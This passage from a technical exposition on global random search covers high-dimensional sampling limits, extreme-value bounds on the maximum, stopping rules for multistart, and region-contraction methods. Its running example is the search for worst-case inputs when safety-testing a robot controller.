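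For the robot with $L=5$, the radius of 0.061 means that a million simulations support a tolerance of about 31 centimetres. Halving that tolerance takes 32 times as many simulations. In twenty dimensions the formula does not apply, because the table gives a radius of 0.65 and a ball that fits in the cube has a radius of at most 0.5. Even the largest ball that fits has a volume of $2.5\times10^{-8}$, so the search needs 187 million draws.

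This growth affects every search method, not only random search. Suppose that $f$ is flat except for one cone with slope $L$ and a height just over $\varepsilon$. Until a method tests an input inside the cone, it gets the same value everywhere, and each test rules out only cone centres within about $\varepsilon/L$ of the tested input. To be certain of finding the cone, any method therefore needs at least $1/\bigl(V_d(\varepsilon/L)^d\bigr)$ evaluations. With $\varepsilon/L = 0.1$, that is 19,000 in five dimensions and $3.9\times10^{21}$ in twenty. For a 99% chance of finding the cone, pure random search needs only 4.6 times as many if the cone's base fits inside the cube, but far more if the cone is in a corner.

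*Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, by Jack Noonan and Anatoly Zhigljavsky, cites Sukharev's result that, in the worst case over Lipschitz functions, no method beats testing a fixed set of points with the smallest possible covering radius. The covering radius is the largest distance from any input to its nearest tested point. Even methods that choose each input based on earlier results do no better, and the best set is the same for every $L$. Using earlier results is still helpful on functions that are easier than the worst case.

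Zhang's method illustrates how hard the exponential growth is to avoid. It picks random directions and tests inputs at equal steps along each one until it leaves the region, so it can reach the near-optimal ball along a direction that passes through it, without a random draw landing there. With the same number of evaluations, the method came closer to the optimum than pure random search on most of the benchmark problems, but Zhang's bound on the expected number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the dimension.

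### Linear functions on balls and cubes

The worst-case function has a narrow peak that random search is unlikely to hit. *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?* (Polyak and Shcherbakov, 2016) instead examines random search on linear functions, which are among the easiest objectives to maximize. They have no false peaks, and a method that follows the slope finds the maximum immediately.

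Polyak and Shcherbakov calculated how many uniform draws it takes to come within 5% of the maximum with 95% probability. On a ball in ten dimensions, the answer is 8.9 million. On the cube with coordinates from $-1$ to $1$, they took the sum of the coordinates, whose maximum $d$ lies at the corner where every coordinate is 1. The inputs within a fraction $a$ of the maximum form a small pyramid at that corner. If $a$ is at most $1/d$, its share of the cube is

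$$p = \frac{(a d)^d}{2^d\, d!}.$$

With $a = 0.05$, this gives 2,400 draws in two dimensions, 12 million in five, $1.1\times10^{13}$ in ten and about $10^{19}$ in fifteen.

A random draw seldom has all its coordinates near the top of their ranges at once. In twenty dimensions, the sum of the coordinates has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.6, while its maximum is 20. Polyak and Shcherbakov drew a million points in each of 100 runs, and the best sum in a run averaged 11.86. The coordinates of points drawn from a high-dimensional ball also crowd towards the middle of their range. They drew 100,000 points from a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1 and plotted two of the coordinates, which can lie anywhere in a disc of radius 1. None of the points came within 0.35 of the disc's edge.

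So a smooth objective with a single peak does not rescue random search. The testers could rescue themselves here by following the slope, since the difficulty comes from ignoring earlier results. Polyak and Shcherbakov also constructed an objective on which following the slope is no help. With the sign reversed for maximisation, it is

$$f(x) = \max\!\left(s-99,\; \frac{99-s}{398}\right)$$

on a ball of radius 100, where $s$ is the position of $x$ along a direction that the searcher does not know. The maximum is 1, at one end of that direction, where $s=100$. At the opposite end is a lower peak with value 0.5. Only inputs with $s$ above 99 slope up towards the maximum, and everywhere else the slope leads to the lower peak. In fifteen dimensions, the region above 99 has a share of the ball on the order of $10^{-15}$. A multistart search, which climbs from many random inputs, will almost certainly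 report 0.5.

A Lipschitz constant $L$ is meaningful only relative to the size of $X$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The function $f$ has $L = 1$, but the ball is 200 units across and the values of $f$ span only one unit, so the region within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ of the maximum can be a tiny fraction of the ball. Rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 does not make an objective easier, because $L$ grows by the same factor as the width of $X$ shrinks.

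According to Polyak and Shcherbakov, Nemirovski and Yudin had already proved that for any optimisation method one can construct a Lipschitz problem that requires exponentially many evaluations. Polyak and Shcherbakov showed that random sampling needs exponentially many evaluations even on problems where other methods do not.

### When the target no longer fits in the cube

Noonan and Zhigljavsky studied closeness in location, where the search has to come within a distance $r$ of a target point. They placed the target uniformly at random in the cube and required a 90% chance of success, averaged over its possible positions. The standard estimate of the number of draws uses the full volume of the ball around the target, $V_d r^d$, as the table above does. This estimate is correct when $r$ is small enough, but in high dimensions, reaching such a small $r$ takes more draws than any practical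 search can make.

In twenty dimensions with $r = 0.9$, the standard estimate is 734 draws, but the search needs about 54,000. With $r = 1.15$, the estimate is 5 draws and the search needs 1,300. Both radii are very loose targets, since two random points in this cube are typically about 1.8 apart. With 100,000 draws, the search reaches $r = 0.87$, while the standard formula gives 0.70. The table's radius of 0.65 for a million draws is too optimistic for the same reason. Because the 90% chance of success is an average, the search is less likely to reach a target in a corner.

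Noonan and Zhigljavsky classify problems by comparing the number of evaluations with $2^d$. Halving each side of the cube divides it into $2^d$ smaller cubes, so fewer than $2^d$ evaluations must leave some of them empty. For searches of between a thousand and a million evaluations, they consider dimensions up to about 10 small and dimensions above about 20 high. In *Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions*, Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas write that in large dimensions it is impossible to give any guarantee that a general random search finds the optimum with reasonable accuracy.

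Noonan and Zhigljavsky reached the same targets with fewer draws by sampling only from a smaller cube around the centre. In twenty dimensions with $r = 0.9$, an inner cube with side 0.8 reduced the number of draws from 54,000 to 40,000. In fifty dimensions with $r = 2$, an inner cube with side 0.4 reduced it from 50,000 to 700. The advantage remained when they made targets near the edges more likely. *High-Dimensional Optimization Set Exploration in the Non-Asymptotic Regime* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2024) builds on this work.

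The gain is smaller than it looks for someone who wants the worst value. The centre of a fifty-dimensional cube lies about 2.04 from a typical point, so a point near the middle almost meets a target radius of 2. Sampling near the middle gives good places to start exploring, but it excludes the corners. On Polyak and Shcherbakov's sum of coordinates, draws from an inner cube with 0.8 times the side cannot exceed 80% of the maximum. If the robot fails only at the extremes of its readings, sampling from an inner cube gives a peak size of zero.

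### Points spread more evenly than random ones

Independent draws leave gaps in some places and clusters in others, which suggests using more evenly spread points instead. Low-discrepancy points are sequences designed so that the share of points in any box stays close to the box's share of the volume. The most widely used are Sobol points, which I. M. Sobol introduced in 1967. Polyak and Shcherbakov compared them with random draws and a regular grid on maximizing the sum of coordinates, using about a million points each. The table gives the best sum found with each method, and the maximum possible sum equals the dimension.

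| Dimension and maximum | Regular grid | Sobol points | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.94 | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 4.41 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.93 | 7.85 |
| 15 | 7.50 | 10.25 | 10.08 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 10.95 | 11.86 |

Sobol points and random draws perform about equally, and neither comes near the maximum in ten or more dimensions. The random column shows averages over a hundred runs, while the Sobol column comes from a single sequence, whose result depends on its settings. In five dimensions, the best sum rose to 4.87 when Polyak and Shcherbakov used only every 133rd point of the sequence, and fell to 2.87 when they used every 128th. The grid did poorly partly because Polyak and Shcherbakov left out the boundary, where this function has its maximum. A grid with points at the corners would find that maximum exactly with 1,024 points in ten dimensions, but it would do no better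 than theirs on a function that peaks between its points.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky found the same pattern for closeness in location. With 1,024 points, Sobol points had a slight advantage over random ones in ten dimensions and a smaller one in twenty. They make an exception for budgets fixed at particular values such as $2^d$, for which special designs exist. Pepelyshev and colleagues also found no visible advantage in large dimensions. Halving each side of a twenty-dimensional cube produces $2^{20}$ smaller cubes, so a million points provide only about one per smaller cube, too few for an even arrangement to differ much from a random one.

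In two or three dimensions, evenly spread points can be worth using, but they give a different kind of guarantee. The formula $(1-p)^n$ requires independent draws, so it does not apply to a fixed Sobol sequence. The testers would have to use the covering radius instead. If that radius is at most $\varepsilon/L$, every input lies within $\varepsilon/L$ of a tested one, and the best tested value is certain to be within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. In high dimensions, even calculating the covering radius is extremely hard, according to Noonan and Zhigljavsky.

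### When fewer dimensions matter

A system with many inputs may respond to only a few of them. Suppose that $f$ depends on $k$ of the $d$ readings and ignores the rest. A uniform draw from the whole cube is also a uniform draw in those $k$ readings, so the near-optimal set has the same share of the volume as it would in a $k$-dimensional cube:

$$p \ge V_k\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)^k,$$

again provided that the ball fits. If only two of twenty readings matter, 145 draws replace $1.8\times10^{22}$ at a radius of 0.1. The number $k$ is the effective dimension, and the testers don't need to know which readings count. Random draws have a real advantage over a regular grid here. A grid with two values for each of twenty readings has about a million points but tests only four combinations of the two readings that matter, whereas a million random draws test a million combinations.

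In the simplest case Polyak and Shcherbakov analyze, the function is linear and depends on a single coordinate of the cube. Random search then needs 59 draws to come within 10% of the maximum with 95% probability, whatever the cube's dimension. For the sum of ten coordinates, it needs $1.12\times10^{10}$ draws to reach the same accuracy.

The sum of ten coordinates also has, in a sense, an effective dimension of one, because it varies only along the diagonal of the cube. This does not help testers who draw uniformly from the cube, because their draws are spread evenly along each coordinate axis but, along the diagonal, cluster around the middle. Testers who knew that only the sum mattered could instead draw one number uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, set all ten coordinates to it and succeed with the same 59 draws. On the ball, all directions are alike, so a linear function of one coordinate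 is no easier than any other linear function, and in ten dimensions it needs the 8.9 million draws mentioned earlier.

In practice the remaining readings usually have some small effect. Let $\eta$ be the most by which all of them together can change $f$ while the $k$ important readings stay fixed. An input whose important readings lie within $(\varepsilon-\eta)/L$ of those of the worst case loses at most $\varepsilon-\eta$ through the important readings and $\eta$ through the others. It is therefore near-optimal, and

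$$p \ge V_k\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\eta}{L}\right)^k \quad \text{if } \varepsilon > \eta.$$

Suppose a robot has twenty readings, three of which matter most, with $L=5$, a tolerance of half a metre, and a combined effect of 20 centimetres from the other seventeen. That effect shrinks the radius from 0.1 to 0.06 and raises the number of draws needed for a 99% chance from about 1,100 to about 5,100, which is still practical. But many weak influences can add up: if each of the seventeen can add 3 centimetres, their total of 51 centimetres exceeds the tolerance, and the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

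Engineers can also lower the dimension through their choice of $X$. If five numbers describe a scene and a simulator turns them into an image with thousands of pixels, the search takes place in five dimensions. The constant $L$ must then describe how fast $f$ changes with the five scene numbers, and the guarantee covers only images that the simulator can produce.

Like $L$, the effective dimension has to come from knowledge of the system. For example, an engineer may be able to see from the controller's code that it never uses a certain sensor. Testing is weaker evidence. Even if changing the slope reading made no difference at a hundred tested inputs, the slope could still matter in the small region where the robot crashes, because the cone between the tested inputs can depend on any of the readings.

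## Estimating how far the maximum lies above the best value found

So far the testers have used only the best of their 299 results, but the other high values can also help estimate the maximum. If the second-best value is far below the best, draws near the top are sparse and the maximum could be well above the best value found. If the top ten values are almost equal, the search may be close to a peak. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, uses these gaps to derive an upper bound on the maximum. The bound requires an assumption about the shape of the peak, but no Lipschitz constant.

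### The law of the highest values

Let $p(\varepsilon)$ be the peak size at tolerance $\varepsilon$. The assumption is that for small $\varepsilon$

$$p(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\alpha},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Statisticians call $\alpha$ the tail index. For a rounded peak in the interior of $X$ it is $d/2$, and for a cone it is $d$. If only $k$ of the readings affect $f$, then $k$ takes the place of $d$. Boender, Rinnooy Kan and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Method for Global Optimization*, give sufficient conditions for $\alpha = d/2$: there is one global optimum, it lies in the interior, and $f$ is twice differentiable there and curves away from it in every direction.

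Write $y_1 \ge y_2 \ge \dots$ for the sampled values in descending order. The fraction of inputs that beat the record is $p(f^*-y_1)$, and for large $n$ it behaves like $E/n$, where $E$ is the exponential variable from the quantile guarantee. Hence

$$P(f^*-y_1 > t) \approx e^{-c\,n\,t^{\alpha}},$$

which is a Weibull distribution. The typical shortfall is proportional to $n^{-1/\alpha}$, so for a rounded peak, halving it takes twice as many draws in two dimensions, 5.7 times as many in five and 1,024 times as many in twenty. The formula doesn't yet give a bound, because nobody knows $c$.

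### De Haan's bound

The statistician Laurens de Haan eliminated $c$ by comparing the two highest values drawn, $y_1$ and $y_2$, in *Estimation of the Minimum of a Function Using Order Statistics* (1981). Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the fractions of inputs with values above $y_1$ and $y_2$, respectively. Only the best draw has a value above $y_2$, and it is equally likely to have any rank among all the inputs with values above $y_2$. The ratio $u_1/u_2$ is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, so it is at most $1-\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$. This step assumes only that no two inputs have the same value.

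Under the power law, $u_1 = c(f^*-y_1)^\alpha$ and $u_2 = c(f^*-y_2)^\alpha$. The constant $c$ cancels in the ratio, so with probability $1-\delta$

$$\frac{f^*-y_1}{f^*-y_2} \le (1-\delta)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Replacing $f^*-y_2$ with $(f^*-y_1)+(y_1-y_2)$ and solving for $f^*$ gives

$$f^* \le y_1 + \frac{y_1-y_2}{(1-\delta)^{-1/\alpha}-1}.$$

The power law holds only near the maximum, so the confidence approaches $1-\delta$ as $n$ grows but can differ from it at finite $n$. The table assumes a rounded interior peak and shows what multiple of the gap $y_1-y_2$ the testers must add to the best value they found.

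| Dimension | $\alpha$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 23 | 248 |
| 20 | 10 | 14 | 94 | 994 |

Suppose the robot's two highest values are $-0.80$ and $-0.82$, a gap of 2 centimetres. With 50% confidence the maximum is at most $-0.74$, and with 90% confidence at most $-0.34$. At 99% confidence the allowance is almost 5 metres, so the bound is too loose to be useful because it permits a collision with an overlap of more than 4 metres.

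The allowance is so large because the two best values are sometimes close together by luck. In 1% of searches $u_1/u_2$ exceeds 0.99, and the gap between the two values is then tiny compared with the remaining distance to the maximum. A 99% bound has to multiply the gap by enough to cover all but those cases, which makes the allowance much larger than needed in an ordinary search. De Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, tried the method on six two-dimensional test functions. On the Beale function, the best of 10,000 draws came within 0.005 of the true minimum on average, while the 99% allowance averaged about 0.5.

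### Using more of the top values

The same reasoning works with the $k$-th highest value in place of the second. Given $y_k$, the $k-1$ better draws spread evenly over the inputs that beat it, so the chance that none of them falls in the top fraction $r$ of those inputs is $(1-r)^{k-1}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$f^* \le y_1 + \frac{y_1-y_k}{\bigl(1-\delta^{1/(k-1)}\bigr)^{-1/\alpha}-1}.$$

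For the robot with $k=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the allowance is 2.3 times the gap between the best value and the tenth-best. If the power law holds down to the tenth-best value, this allowance is on average about 24 times smaller than the one from two values. *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution* (Hall, 1982) likewise improved on earlier estimates by using more of the top values as the sample grows, instead of a fixed few.

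The shorter, ten-value bound depends more heavily on $\alpha$. Suppose the testers assume a rounded peak, with $\alpha = 2.5$, but the worst case is at a corner where $\alpha = 5$. The confidence of the two-value bound falls from 99% to $0.99^{5/2.5}$, or 98%, while that of the ten-value bound falls to 79%. Choosing $\alpha$ too high makes the bounds conservative, and for a Lipschitz objective that follows the power law, $\alpha$ is never more than $d$. Cautious testers could therefore use $\alpha = 5$ throughout, which doubles the two-value allowance at 99% to 497 times the gap.

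One could also estimate $\alpha$ from the sample, but Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky advise against it. They write that $\alpha$ is notoriously difficult to estimate, and that estimating the maximum accurately this way would take an astronomically large sample. They prefer to derive $\alpha$ from what is known about $f$, and they consider the power law itself such a mild assumption that one can always make it.

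The power law can fail even when the distribution has a finite upper limit. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) study such distributions, which belong to a class called the Gumbel domain. For example, if $p(\varepsilon) = e^{-1/\varepsilon}$, the peak size falls from 0.000045 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 0.000000002 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, and eventually falls faster than any power of $\varepsilon$. This cannot happen if the function has a Lipschitz constant, even an unknown one, because $p$ then cannot shrink faster than $\varepsilon^d$. Very jagged functions can also cause trouble. *Average case behavior of random search for the maximum* (1997) examines random draws along a path of Brownian motion, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere. For almost every fixed path, the error multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ has no limiting distribution, although it does have one when averaged over all paths.

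The top values can also help the testers decide when to stop, and they are a better guide than waiting for a new record because they change more often. After 299 draws, the tenth-highest value changes after 33 more draws on average, while the expected wait for a new record is infinite. The probability that the next $m$ draws after the first $n$ bring no new record is $n/(n+m)$, so there is an even chance that another 299 draws bring none. Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky describe a rule that uses changes in the top values to judge whether further sampling is likely to shorten the confidence interval enough to justify the extra draws.

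### How many peaks remain unseen

In multistart, the testers climb from each random input to a local peak. They then have to judge whether there are peaks they have never reached. Suppose $n$ climbs have found $w$ different peaks. If $n = 200$ and $w = 3$, a fourth peak with a large region of attraction seems unlikely.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, put numbers on this intuition. Each climb is like drawing a ball from an urn with an unknown number of colours, where the share of each colour is the share of $X$ covered by one region of attraction. The usual maximum-likelihood method fails here, because its estimate of the number of peaks is infinite whatever the results. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before the search. Every number of peaks is equally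 probable, and given that number, every division of $X$ among the regions of attraction is equally probable. Updating on the results gives

$$\text{expected number of peaks} = \frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2},$$

$$\text{expected unseen share of } X = \frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)},$$

$$P(\text{all peaks found}) = \prod_{i=1}^{w}\frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}.$$

The estimates depend only on the number of climbs, $n$, and the number of distinct peaks they reach, $w$. Nine climbs that reach three peaks three times each therefore give the same estimates as nine that reach one peak seven times and the other two once each, although the uneven result suggests that there are small regions that are easy to miss.

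The simplest rule is to stop when the expected number of peaks exceeds the number found by at most 0.5. This happens after $2w^2+3w+2$ climbs, which is 29 for three peaks, 232 for ten and 20,302 for a hundred. The rule is not demanding, since after 29 climbs that found three peaks, the third formula gives only a 65% probability that there are no others, although the expected unseen share of $X$ is just 1.5%. Testers who don't care about peaks with tiny regions of attraction can instead stop when that share falls below a chosen limit.

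Boender and Rinnooy Kan also let the user assign penalties to missed local optima and to each further local search, and worked out when to stop to keep the expected total penalty low. In their experiments on a standard function with ten local optima, only the rule with a fixed penalty for any missed optimum ran long enough to find the last one, but it ran twice as long as necessary.

All of these rules assume that the starts are independent and that the chance of reaching each peak stays fixed. They also depend on the prior, which makes very small regions of attraction improbable. With four peaks, the prior probability that a particular one has a region smaller than a hundred-thousandth of $X$ is about 0.00003. There is little reason to believe that such a small region is so unlikely for a controller with a rare software fault. Boender and Rinnooy Kan call the uniform prior inappropriate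 when the user has specific knowledge about the peaks.

Lagaris and Tsoulos (2008), in *Stopping rules for box-constrained stochastic global optimization*, compared the rule based on the expected number of peaks with three rules of their own. On a four-dimensional function with 100 local optima, the expected-peaks rule stopped the search after it had found 12 optima on average, using about 7,800 evaluations. The new rules found 73 to 95 of them but took between 5 and 9 million evaluations. On the Shubert function, all four rules found all 400 optima, but the expected-peaks rule took 8 million evaluations and the new rules took 0.2 to 0.6 million.

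One of the new rules, called double-box, shows where the improvement comes from. The program draws from a box twice the size of $X$ and records what fraction of draws falls inside $X$. It stops when the variance of this fraction has dropped to half of its value at the last discovery of a new optimum. Because the fraction doesn't depend on $f$ and its variance falls at roughly the same rate in every search, the program in effect continues until it has done about twice as many climbs as it had at the last discovery. That is a sensible time to stop, but it gives no information about what remains to be found. Estimating what remains is also difficult in combinatorial problems, where the inputs are discrete. Alyahya and Rowe write that no existing method estimates the number of local optima well in all cases, for example when the regions of attraction differ in size.

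### Combining draws, clusters and climbs

Multistart wastes most of its climbs on peaks it has already found. The BRST algorithm (Boender, Rinnooy Kan, Stougie and Timmer) is designed to climb only once in each region of attraction, and it ends with a version of de Haan's bound. Restated for maximisation, it works as follows.

1. Draw 50 inputs uniformly, add them to all earlier draws, and keep the best 10% of the total.
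2. Move each of these inputs one step uphill, so that they gather around the peaks.
3. Grow a cluster around each known peak by adding the nearest remaining input, until the next one is too far away to belong. The cut-off is the distance at which a point would be this isolated with only 1% probability if the draws were uniform.
4. Climb from the best input outside all clusters, grow a new cluster there, and repeat until every input belongs to one.
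5. If this round revealed a new peak, return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

Boender and colleagues ran the algorithm on seven standard test functions with two to six dimensions. It found the true optimum every time, using between 235 and 755 evaluations on average. Its stopping rule is still a rule of thumb. A new batch of 50 draws has a 61% chance of missing a region of attraction that covers 1% of $X$. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer analyse three clustering methods of this type in *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part I*. Their Part II presents successors that find all relevant local optima with probability one, but this is again only a guarantee of eventual success.

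The confidence bound at the end of BRST uses the two highest values among the random draws, because de Haan's law doesn't apply to values reached by climbing. A climb can still disprove a bound by reaching a value above it. If the robot's best draws are $-0.80$ and $-0.82$ and a climb reaches $-0.60$, de Haan's formula gives bounds that are too low at confidence levels up to $(0.20/0.22)^{2.5}$, or 79%, so only higher levels are useful.

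The resulting intervals were wide. For a function with a minimum of $-10.15$, the 99% interval had a length of 20. Boender and colleagues thought the intervals were short enough for some practical use, but admitted that they hardly reflect the confidence a user gains from the local searches.

### A peak that no draw has touched

Suppose the testers vary only two of the robot's readings, so that $X$ is a square of area 1. The worst case is a gap of 80 centimetres at an interior point $c$, and the objective is

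$$f(x) = -0.8 - \|x-c\|^2.$$

The near-optimal set is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the power law holds exactly with $\alpha=1$. A typical set of 1,000 draws might have $-0.8003$ and $-0.8006$ as its highest values. De Haan's bound then puts the maximum at no more than $-0.7706$ with 99% confidence, which is correct and only 3 centimetres above the true maximum. Climbs from all 1,000 draws end at $c$. By the Bayesian formulas, the expected number of peaks is 1.002, the expected unseen share of $X$ is 0.000002, and the probability that the search has found every peak is 99.8%.

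Suppose instead that the controller has a fault. For inputs inside a disc of radius 0.01, far from $c$, it steers into the obstacle and $f$ rises to 0.5. Elsewhere, $f$ is unchanged. The disc covers 0.000314 of the square, so 1,000 draws all miss it with probability 73%. If they do, and no climb from outside steps into the disc, the testers get the same values, the same single peak and the same estimates as before. But the bound is now 1.27 metres too low, and the unseen region is more than 150 times as large as expected.

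If a single draw landed in the disc and had a value of 0.2, the gap between the two highest values would be a metre and the allowance would be 99 metres. The testers would then know that something was wrong, but only because they had already found the fault. They need about 14,700 evaluations for a 99% chance of a draw in the disc, the same number as they would need without extreme-value theory.

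De Haan's theorem still holds here, because with enough draws the highest values will come from inside the disc and follow the peak's power law. But like the convergence theorems, it gives no number of draws that is enough for every peak size.

De Carvalho's experiments include a similar case. With its sign reversed, the Easom function is almost flat over a square domain 200 units wide, with one narrow peak of height 1. After 10,000 draws, the best value averaged 0.33 and the 99% upper limit averaged 22.3. The average interval easily contains the true maximum, but some searches missed the peak. The function exceeds 0.0001 only within a square of side $\pi$ around the peak, which covers 0.025% of the domain. All 10,000 draws miss this square in about 8% of searches. In those searches, the two highest values are both close to zero, and the "99%" limit is below 0.01. With 299 draws, this happens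 in 93% of searches.

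## Region contraction and the risk of discarding the maximum

Uniform sampling over all of $X$ uses most of its evaluations on inputs that put the robot in no danger. Region contraction tries to avoid this by repeatedly shrinking the search region around the worst inputs found so far and sampling again inside it. This can greatly reduce the number of evaluations, but the search never returns to the discarded parts of $X$, which may contain the worst-case input.

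### Stochastic region contraction

In *Microphone array optimization by stochastic region contraction*, Berger and Silverman (1991) proposed a method of this kind to find the best spacings and gains (volume settings) for a row of microphones. Their objective had hundreds or thousands of local optima, any of which could trap a gradient method. Restated for maximisation, stochastic region contraction works as follows.

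1. Draw $n$ inputs uniformly from the current region, which at first is all of $X$.
2. Keep the $m$ inputs with the highest values.
3. Find the smallest box that contains these $m$ inputs, with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.
4. Make this box the current region and return to the first step.
5. Stop when the box is smaller than a chosen size or the evaluations run out, and report the best input found.

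Suppose that the near-optimal set covers a millionth of $X$ and that each contraction halves the volume of the region. After 20 contractions, the region is about as small as the near-optimal set. With 100 draws per stage, the search has then used 2,000 evaluations, whereas pure random search needs 4.6 million for a 99% chance of a hit. But the smaller search succeeds only if every contraction keeps the maximum inside the region. The first 100 draws have about a one in 10,000 chance of landing in the near-optimal set, so the search relies on the slopes around the peak to choose where to contract.

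On the microphone problem, the method was 30 to 50 times faster than simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some steps to worse inputs but fewer of them over time. Berger and Silverman also note that the method suits parallel computers, which can evaluate all the draws of one stage at once. In an earlier project summary, *A Microphone Array System for Speech Recognition*, Silverman called the resulting placements "globally optimal". The contraction steps alone cannot establish that, because they do not check the regions the search discarded.

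#### Locating a talker in a room

The method's best results come from a different acoustic problem, locating the source of a sound in a room. For each candidate position, a program shifts the microphone recordings to cancel the sound's travel time from that position and adds them up. If the source is there, the recordings line up and their sum has high power. This power is the objective, and its inputs are the three coordinates of the position. The objective has many local maxima, so engineers used to evaluate it at every point of a fine grid, which was too slow for a live system.

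In *A Real-Time SRP-PHAT Source Location Implementation using Stochastic Region Contraction(SRC)*, Do, Silverman and Yu (2007) tested the contraction method on recordings of human talkers. They reported that it reduced computation by more than two orders of magnitude compared with grid search, with almost no loss in accuracy. In a follow-up paper, *A Fast Microphone Array SRP-PHAT Source Location Implementation*, Do and Silverman (2007) reported a reduction of about three orders of magnitude compared with a fairly fine grid. The description of Do's published program, *Acoustic source localization using SRP-PHAT* (2009), claims a reduction of more than three orders of magnitude.

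The ratio of evaluations in a grid search to those in a contraction search depends heavily on the grid spacing. A room of 6 by 4 by 3 metres contains 72 million grid points at a spacing of 1 centimetre but 576,000 at 5 centimetres. If a contraction search takes 10,000 evaluations, the fine grid takes 7,200 times as many and the coarse grid about 58 times as many.

An earlier experiment by Silverman, in *An Algorithm for Determining Talker Location using a Linear Microphone Array*, used eight microphones and one loud talker. An answer counted as accurate if it fell inside a rectangle of 20 centimetres by 1 metre, and more than 90% did. Contraction took about a tenth as much computation as a full search from a coarse grid to a fine one, with virtually no loss in accuracy.

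Silverman also found that wrong locations tended to have low values of the objective, so a program could reject them. He considered about five locations per second enough for a typical talker, so if one search discards the true position, a new search starts a fifth of a second later. Discarding the maximum is far more serious for the robot's testers, because they may never search that part of $X$ again and could mistake a low value for a good result.

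Khanal and Silverman (2015), in *Multi-stage rejection sampling (MSRS)*, write that earlier volume-contraction methods performed worse in conversations among several talkers close together, where each talker produces a separate peak.

#### The size of the first sample

If the testers assume a size for the peak, they can use the formula for pure random search to calculate the number of draws needed in the first stage. Suppose the peak around the talker fills a cube with sides of 40 centimetres, which is 1/1,125 of the example room. Then 5,179 draws have a 99% chance of hitting it. If the cube's sides are half as long, a 99% chance requires about 41,000 draws.

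The method in *Global optimization through randomized group search in contracting regions* (2016) takes enough draws at each stage for the best one to estimate the true optimum to a set accuracy and confidence. Without an assumption about $f$, enough draws can ensure with that confidence that the best one ranks in a chosen top fraction of inputs, but no number of draws can ensure that its value is close to the optimum. The method then builds its next region from small neighbourhoods around the best inputs, instead of one box that contains them all. This avoids sampling the space between two distant peaks, but it also discards more of the region at each step.

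### Coarse-to-fine contraction on a grid

Do and Silverman's coarse-to-fine version replaces the random draws with a grid. It evaluates a coarse grid, puts a box around the best points, and lays a finer grid inside the box. In their tests on human talkers, it took about as much computation as the random version overall, and about 63% as much when the recordings were very noisy.

The grid version is certain to hit a peak that is wide enough, but the random version can miss it. Suppose a cube with sides of 1 is divided into 1,000 small cubes with sides of 0.1, and the grid has a point at the centre of each. If a peak fills a cube-shaped region at least 0.1 wide, with sides parallel to the axes, at least one grid point will hit it. A thousand random draws miss a peak exactly 0.1 wide with 37% probability.

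For a peak 0.05 wide, the advantage almost disappears. If the peak's position is random, the grid hits it with about 15% probability and the random draws with about 12%. But rerunning the same grid gives the same result, while new random draws have another 12% chance. Testers who use a grid can get a similar benefit by shifting it randomly before each run.

A coarse grid is safe when the peak is broad, and in acoustics, using low frequencies broadens it. *Accelerated speech source localization via a hierarchical search of steered response power* goes from coarse to fine in frequency as well as in space. The lowest frequencies in speech have wavelengths comparable to the size of the room (about 1.7 metres at 200 hertz), so the power changes slowly with position and a few widely spaced points are enough to find the right area. Higher frequencies, with wavelengths of a few centimetres, then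 locate the source more precisely. The robot's testers cannot broaden the peak of $f$ in this way unless they can construct a smoother version of $f$ whose highest values lie in the same places.

### The probability of losing the maximum at each stage

Let $X_1 = X$ be the first region and $X_j$ the region at stage $j$. Choose a set around the worst-case input and call it the target. For a stage to succeed, at least one draw must hit the target, the search must keep a hit among its best $m$ inputs, and the new box must contain the worst-case input. The probability $\delta_j$ that stage $j$ fails, given that all earlier stages succeeded, is then at most

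$$\delta_j \le (1-p_j)^{n_j} + r_j + b_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the target's share of $X_j$ and $n_j$ is the number of draws. The term $r_j$ is the probability that the draws hit the target but the search keeps none of the hits, and $b_j$ is the probability that it keeps a hit but the new box excludes the worst-case input. Over $K$ stages,

$$P(\text{worst-case input lost}) \le \sum_{j=1}^{K}\delta_j.$$

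The sum is valid even though each stage depends on the previous ones, because a search that loses the worst-case input must lose it at some particular stage. With ten stages and a total allowance of 0.05, each stage may fail with probability 0.005. Dividing the allowance this way less than doubles the draws needed per stage. If $p_j = 0.01$, reducing the chance of missing the target from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of draws from 299 to 528. If the number of stages is not fixed in advance, the testers can allow $0.05/2^j$ for stage $j$, since these allowances never add up to more than 0.05.

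The term $(1-p)^n$ gives only the probability that all $n$ samples miss the target. The search may also discard a sample that hits the target, and the ranking term $r_j$ accounts for this risk. Its size depends on the choice of target. If the target is the near-optimal set, $r_j$ is zero because every input in that set scores higher than every input outside it, but the set may be tiny and therefore hard to hit. The whole base of the peak is easier to hit, but inputs near its edge have low values, so the search may discard them.

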